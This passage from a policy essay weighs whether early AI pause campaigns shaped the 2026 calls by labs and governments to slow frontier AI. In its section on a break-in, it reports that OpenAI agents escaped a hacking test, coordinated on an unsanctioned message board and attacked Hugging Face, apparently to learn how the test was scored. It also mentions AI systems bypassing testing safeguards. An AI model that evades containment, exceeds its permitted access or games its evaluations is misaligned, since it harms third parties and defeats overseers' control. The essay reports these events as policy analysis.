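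A public mention is a low bar, because it includes members who dismiss the danger. The reported doubling time of five and a half months is also doubtful, because the tally grew from about five members to 40 in more than three years, which means it doubled roughly once a year. The faster rate might describe a recent spurt.

*What Washington Says About AGI* found about half as many. An AI model searched the web for every member's statements, and a second model scored how seriously each member took AGI. The author checked the quotations and some of the scores. About 20 members scored high enough to be counted, but roughly a third of them worried mainly about losing a race to China, so they are unlikely to support a pause. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, some of whom may have said little in public.

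The two counts used different tests, so the difference between 20 and 40 does not measure growth. Neither count can separate the campaign's influence from that of AI itself. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, introducing an August interview with Leicht, said AI's prominence felt very different from six months earlier and mentioned escaped models and data centre protests.

More discussion of AI has not brought the parties together. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that members' views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more safeguards and Republicans mostly preferring to leave the industry alone. This split would make a treaty harder to get through the Senate.

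### The four questions

1. **What blocked adoption?** Neither the United States nor China was ready to stop, and most members of Congress who opposed a moratorium feared helping China. The treaty draft has an answer to that fear because it binds both countries, but no government had taken it up. The moratorium bill has only an export ban.
2. **What grew afterwards?** More than 130 British and Canadian lawmakers signed warnings about superintelligence, though most of them asked for regulation rather than a ban. Researchers now have a detailed treaty text and have begun to work on its weak points. Data centre pauses won support in both parties, mostly for local reasons. Sanders went on to propose a permanent ban on superintelligence in September.
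3. **What costs followed?** The moratorium bill drew immediate attacks from moderate Democrats and tied AI safety to a fight over electricity and water. It does not seem to have discredited its backers or stopped senators from negotiating a milder safety bill. The larger risk is that a national pause might pass without a treaty, and that has not happened.
4. **What else could explain the outcome?** Rising electricity bills, the midterm elections and more capable AI models would have changed the politics without any campaign. Warnings from inside the industry, including the employees' letter in July, probably also carried more weight with legislators than another petition.

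## The 2026 slowdown calls by AI companies and governments

Until the summer of 2026, most public demands to slow frontier AI came from people outside the companies building it. Then OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Within five months, the heads of several leading laboratories, more than 20 governments and the British prime minister had called for some kind of restraint. Advocates of early treaty pushes had been preparing for such a moment since 2023. If that work helped, its influence should be visible in what these calls asked for and the reasons given for them.

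### A break-in and a letter from employees

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

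In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Martin says the break-in hurt nobody and did little damage, but OpenAI had effectively lost control of its technology. The break-in is the clearest warning shot so far.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By contrast, few people at the leading laboratories had signed the 2023 pause letter. The 2026 signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

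The letter asked for the ability to slow down later. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and gave up little by doing so because it committed them to nothing. But *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), a CNN story, presented it as a call to slow AI and connected it with the OpenAI break-in, which the letter's statement does not mention.

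### The laboratory heads in September

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, echoed the warning. In 2022 he had written about building influence through small wins.

On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

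The essay proposed three steps. Each laboratory would let outside evaluators work on site with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI did the same, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

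Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei within hours. Days before the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs had already promised to support international ways of deciding when development should "slow or stop". *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the general direction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

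### A week at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders opened nine days after the essay was published. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing AI safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland and Norway launched a declaration that the most advanced models must stay under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) begins with the technology's benefits and risks, then mentions AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

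Sources differ on how many countries had signed. The Future of Life Institute counted 22, but the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the European Union signed and wanted to explore an international body to set and enforce standards. By Friday, 26 countries had signed, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), which describes a call for compulsory safety tests and independent audits. Neither the United States nor China had joined.

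On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres asked in his farewell address for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Campaigners wanted stronger measures. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing but demanded licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

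Senator Bernie Sanders's new bill also came out that Wednesday. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. It went much further than his March bill on data centres.

### The White House accord and the November proposals

Trump responded on 29 September with a one-page accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House. He called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. The vice president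 said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", which could make a bill banning superintelligence awkward to debate.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, three of the leading laboratories made further statements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside laboratories. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to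 prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit.

The same day, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Hassabis endorsed the idea. Burnham also suggested that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the compact could become a reason to postpone the bill.

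### Pacing compared with a pause or a ban

The proposals differ most in what they would make a laboratory stop doing:

| Date | Proposal | What would have to stop or wait | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Companies, or governments if companies did not act |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
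| July 2026 | Employees' letter | Nothing yet | A US-backed international effort to develop the tools |
| September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Nothing outright, but progress would slow | Companies first, then governments |
| September 2026 | Sanders's bill | Superintelligence, permanently | A new federal department |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Nothing | Companies, with outside evaluators |
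| November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Use of a new model to develop the next, for 60 to 90 days | The federal government |
| November 2026 | OpenAI memo | AI beyond a shared limit, until its safeguards are proven | Laboratories would have to supply the proof |
| November 2026 | Manchester Compact | Nothing specific so far | Governments that join |

Amodei's wait is shorter than the six months in the 2023 letter and covers only one use of a model, so a company could still sell the model to customers while it waited. But the wait would apply to every new model and a government would enforce it, whereas the 2023 letter called for a single pause and relied mainly on the companies to arrange it. Amodei's second plan would therefore restrict laboratories less at any one time, but possibly for much longer.

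The OpenAI memo comes closest to what campaigners had asked for. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, it would keep developers below a threshold until they met a condition. But the statement also requires strong public support, while a company could satisfy the memo's test with technical evidence alone.

### Whether radical demands helped the moderates

The heads of the AI labs avoided the campaigners' vocabulary. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable". Altman also said that pacing did not mean stopping. The employees' letter refers to buying time and does not use the word "pause".

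They may have chosen the milder word, "pacing", for tactical reasons, because they believe in something milder, or both. The executives certainly distanced themselves from the campaigners, and doing so had helped the moderates in the Austrian climate experiment. "Pacing" also caught on quickly. Guterres was using it eight weeks after the employees' letter.

There is little sign that the contrast helped them with the US government. The White House could compare Amodei's first plan with Sanders's far more radical permanent ban, but six days after Sanders announced the ban, the administration settled for an accord weaker than what Amodei wanted. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", which suggests that officials did not see him as the reasonable alternative to Sanders. This fits what Simpson and colleagues found about radical goals.

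A more radical group inside the companies may have mattered more. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. AI companies compete for these employees. Amodei says rival companies became more interested in a safety practice when recruits explained that it had drawn them to Anthropic. Employees who want a halt can therefore put pressure on executives that outside protesters cannot. Some of those employees may have taken the idea from pause campaigners, but nobody has traced how they formed their views.

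Amodei, at least, knew about the early campaign and rejected it. In the September essay, he links to the 2023 letter and writes that pausing "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two to study them would be valuable.

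Amodei, one of the most prominent converts to a slowdown, explained his change of position by pointing to the technology. This supports Carl Shulman's argument for waiting, which is that evidence of powerful AI would make restraint easier to propose. The early letter may still have helped, because Amodei might have found it harder to ask for a slowdown if nobody had discussed one before.

### Elmore's claim that early requests moved opinion

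Holly Elmore made the case for early requests in June 2026, about a month before the break-in. Her *Overton window shift amnesia* argues that campaigns such as those for civil rights and same-sex marriage have to push an idea from unthinkable to accepted, and that people then forget they ever opposed it. She thinks this is happening to the idea of an AI pause. Three years earlier, AI safety experts in Berkeley had told her that a pause was almost impossible and that talk of extinction was too strange for a mass movement.

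Elmore listed several signs of change. Americans, she wrote, now ranked the danger of AI above abortion or guns as an issue. Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, had called extinction risk the country's most urgent priority. The day before she wrote, the US government had used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which she called a partial pause. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had shared an article arguing that AI development should stop at once if the companies' warnings were true, with the comment "Yes".

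The date of the essay helps her case. Opinion was already moving in June, so the Hugging Face attack cannot explain all of the change. She does not claim that campaigners created support for a pause, since she says the idea polled well straight after the 2023 letter. The subject became more important to people afterwards, and campaigners' repeated warnings could plausibly have contributed to that.

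Some of Elmore's other examples now look weaker. Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, less than three weeks after the government forced their withdrawal. Sacks later attacked Amodei's November plan, so the "Yes" was probably a jab at executives who warned of disaster and kept building. Romney had written an AI safety bill in 2024, which suggests his concern predates most of the campaigning she describes.

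More fundamentally, Elmore's theory is hard to test. If people forget that campaigners persuaded them, their failure to credit campaigners proves nothing either way. Documents written at the time are better evidence than memories, and they give campaigners some credit.

Senator Sanders is the clearest example of the influence of early campaigning, which helped supply him with both arguments and a goal. His March announcement cited the 2023 letter, and his September bill adopted the main demand of the Statement on Superintelligence but made the ban permanent.

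Other documents point to the companies' own staff and products. Amodei's September essay takes its title and central phrase from the employees' letter, which it links to. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration mentions recent misbehaviour by AI systems. When governments began to discuss an international body, none is known to have proposed the detailed treaty text that researchers had published in November 2025. They asked for tests, audits and incident reports, which were easier to accept and which companies and regulators had discussed for years. Amodei modelled embedded evaluators on banking supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

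Elmore is probably right that years of warnings made people readier to worry. Martin offers some independent support, since he lists the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings as one of three causes of the autumn's shift in opinion. But the other two are the Hugging Face attack and attempts to misuse AI for biological weapons, and he calls Amodei's essay the most immediate cause of the attention. Campaigners may be partly responsible for the growing fear of AI, but the preference for pacing AI development over pausing it did not come from them.

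### Faster progress and commercial interest

Rising capabilities would have changed the debate even without the break-in. In June Amodei was already contrasting how fast AI was advancing with how slowly political institutions move. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That progress made the campaigners' old warnings sound more realistic, whether or not politicians had heard them before.

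Companies also had selfish reasons to want a slowdown. A rule that preserves the current order benefits whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote in his first essay that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

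But the calls also set AI companies back. Their shares fell after the September essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. In November Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). VandeHei and Allen put the delay at six weeks. That is much shorter than the campaigners wanted, but the 2023 letter had not persuaded any laboratory to stop even briefly.

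Concern and self-interest are hard to tell apart here because both lead to the same request. Martin describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would lose by slowing down alone. An executive who was frightened of AI would therefore ask for a law that binds everyone, and so would a cynical executive who wanted to protect a lead.

Martin also explains why governments might resist a slowdown. Spending on AI equipment and buildings may reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so slowing down could hurt the whole economy. PauseAI's leaders had predicted that growing dependence on AI would make the politics harder. In late 2026 that prediction and Shulman's both looked partly right, because executives had become more willing to slow down and the government had more to lose from a slowdown.

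### Who resisted, and why

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies design to protect themselves. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses building many small custom models could not. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic as too lax, calling even its best safety standards "woefully inadequate". Sacks's complaint applies to any costly rule that a large company supports, not only to a pause, and Vice President Vance had made a similar one in Paris in 2025.

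The September calls for a slowdown led to the antitrust suit. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Companies risk such suits when they seek a voluntary agreement before a law. If Congress ordered every laboratory to wait, they would not need to agree among themselves.

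Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. The timing suggests that he was reacting to the laboratory heads, although the remark could apply equally to the warnings of 2023. His tone later softened, but his position on binding rules barely changed. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

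The White House accord may have been a more effective form of resistance than the insults, because officials could now answer demands for a law by pointing to it, as the Reagan administration had pointed to arms talks. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Both sides also spent money on the November midterm elections. On the industry's side, Leading the Future had appealed partly to donors' fear of a pause. On the other side, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. After the Senate results came in, Aguirre's institute issued a statement headed "The pro-human movement is winning", but an advocacy group's own verdict is weak evidence. Voters were also angry about data centres and electricity bills, so the results do not measure how many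 of them wanted to slow AI research.

### What had been agreed by early December

During the Chinese president's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This was the most significant move between the two leading AI powers, though a small one, and Amodei praised it in his November essay. A hotline does not limit what either country builds, but it gives their officials a channel that a later agreement could use.

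Six American companies had signed the voluntary accord, 26 countries had backed a declaration, and Anthropic had begun working with evaluators on its premises. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. No government had a mandate to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, and the Manchester Compact was still a plan for the following year. The conference on autonomous weapons, which had taken far longer to prepare, had also ended in November without a commitment to binding rules.

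The events of 2026 therefore opened an agenda window. Heads of government publicly discussed limits on AI, and the leaders of AI laboratories spoke to the Security Council about them. The decision window, in which governments could have adopted such limits, stayed closed because the US president opposed binding rules and China had not joined the declaration.

### The four questions

1. **What blocked adoption?** The Trump administration rejected international governance and preferred that companies police themselves. Neither the United States nor China joined the September declaration. Laboratories would not slow down much alone, and American competition law made it risky for them to agree to slow down together.
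2. **What grew afterwards?** Executives who had not supported a pause in 2023 asked for legal limits on their own companies in 2026. More than 20 governments called for human control of frontier AI, and Sanders turned the campaign for a superintelligence ban into a bill. Early advocacy contributed most clearly to that bill. The milder proposals borrowed their language from the employees' letter.
3. **What costs followed?** The September calls led to a lawsuit and to attacks from the White House, and the companies' share prices suffered. The voluntary accord gave officials a reason to put off a law. Little of this traces back to the pause advocacy of 2023 to 2025, apart from the industry's warnings to donors about people who wanted to slow AI down.
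4. **What else could explain the outcome?** The Hugging Face attack, much faster progress and unrest among laboratory staff would probably have produced some of these calls without any earlier campaign. Leading companies also stood to gain from rules that preserved their position. On the other side, economic dependence on AI and rivalry with China gave the US government reasons to refuse whatever campaigners had said in earlier years.
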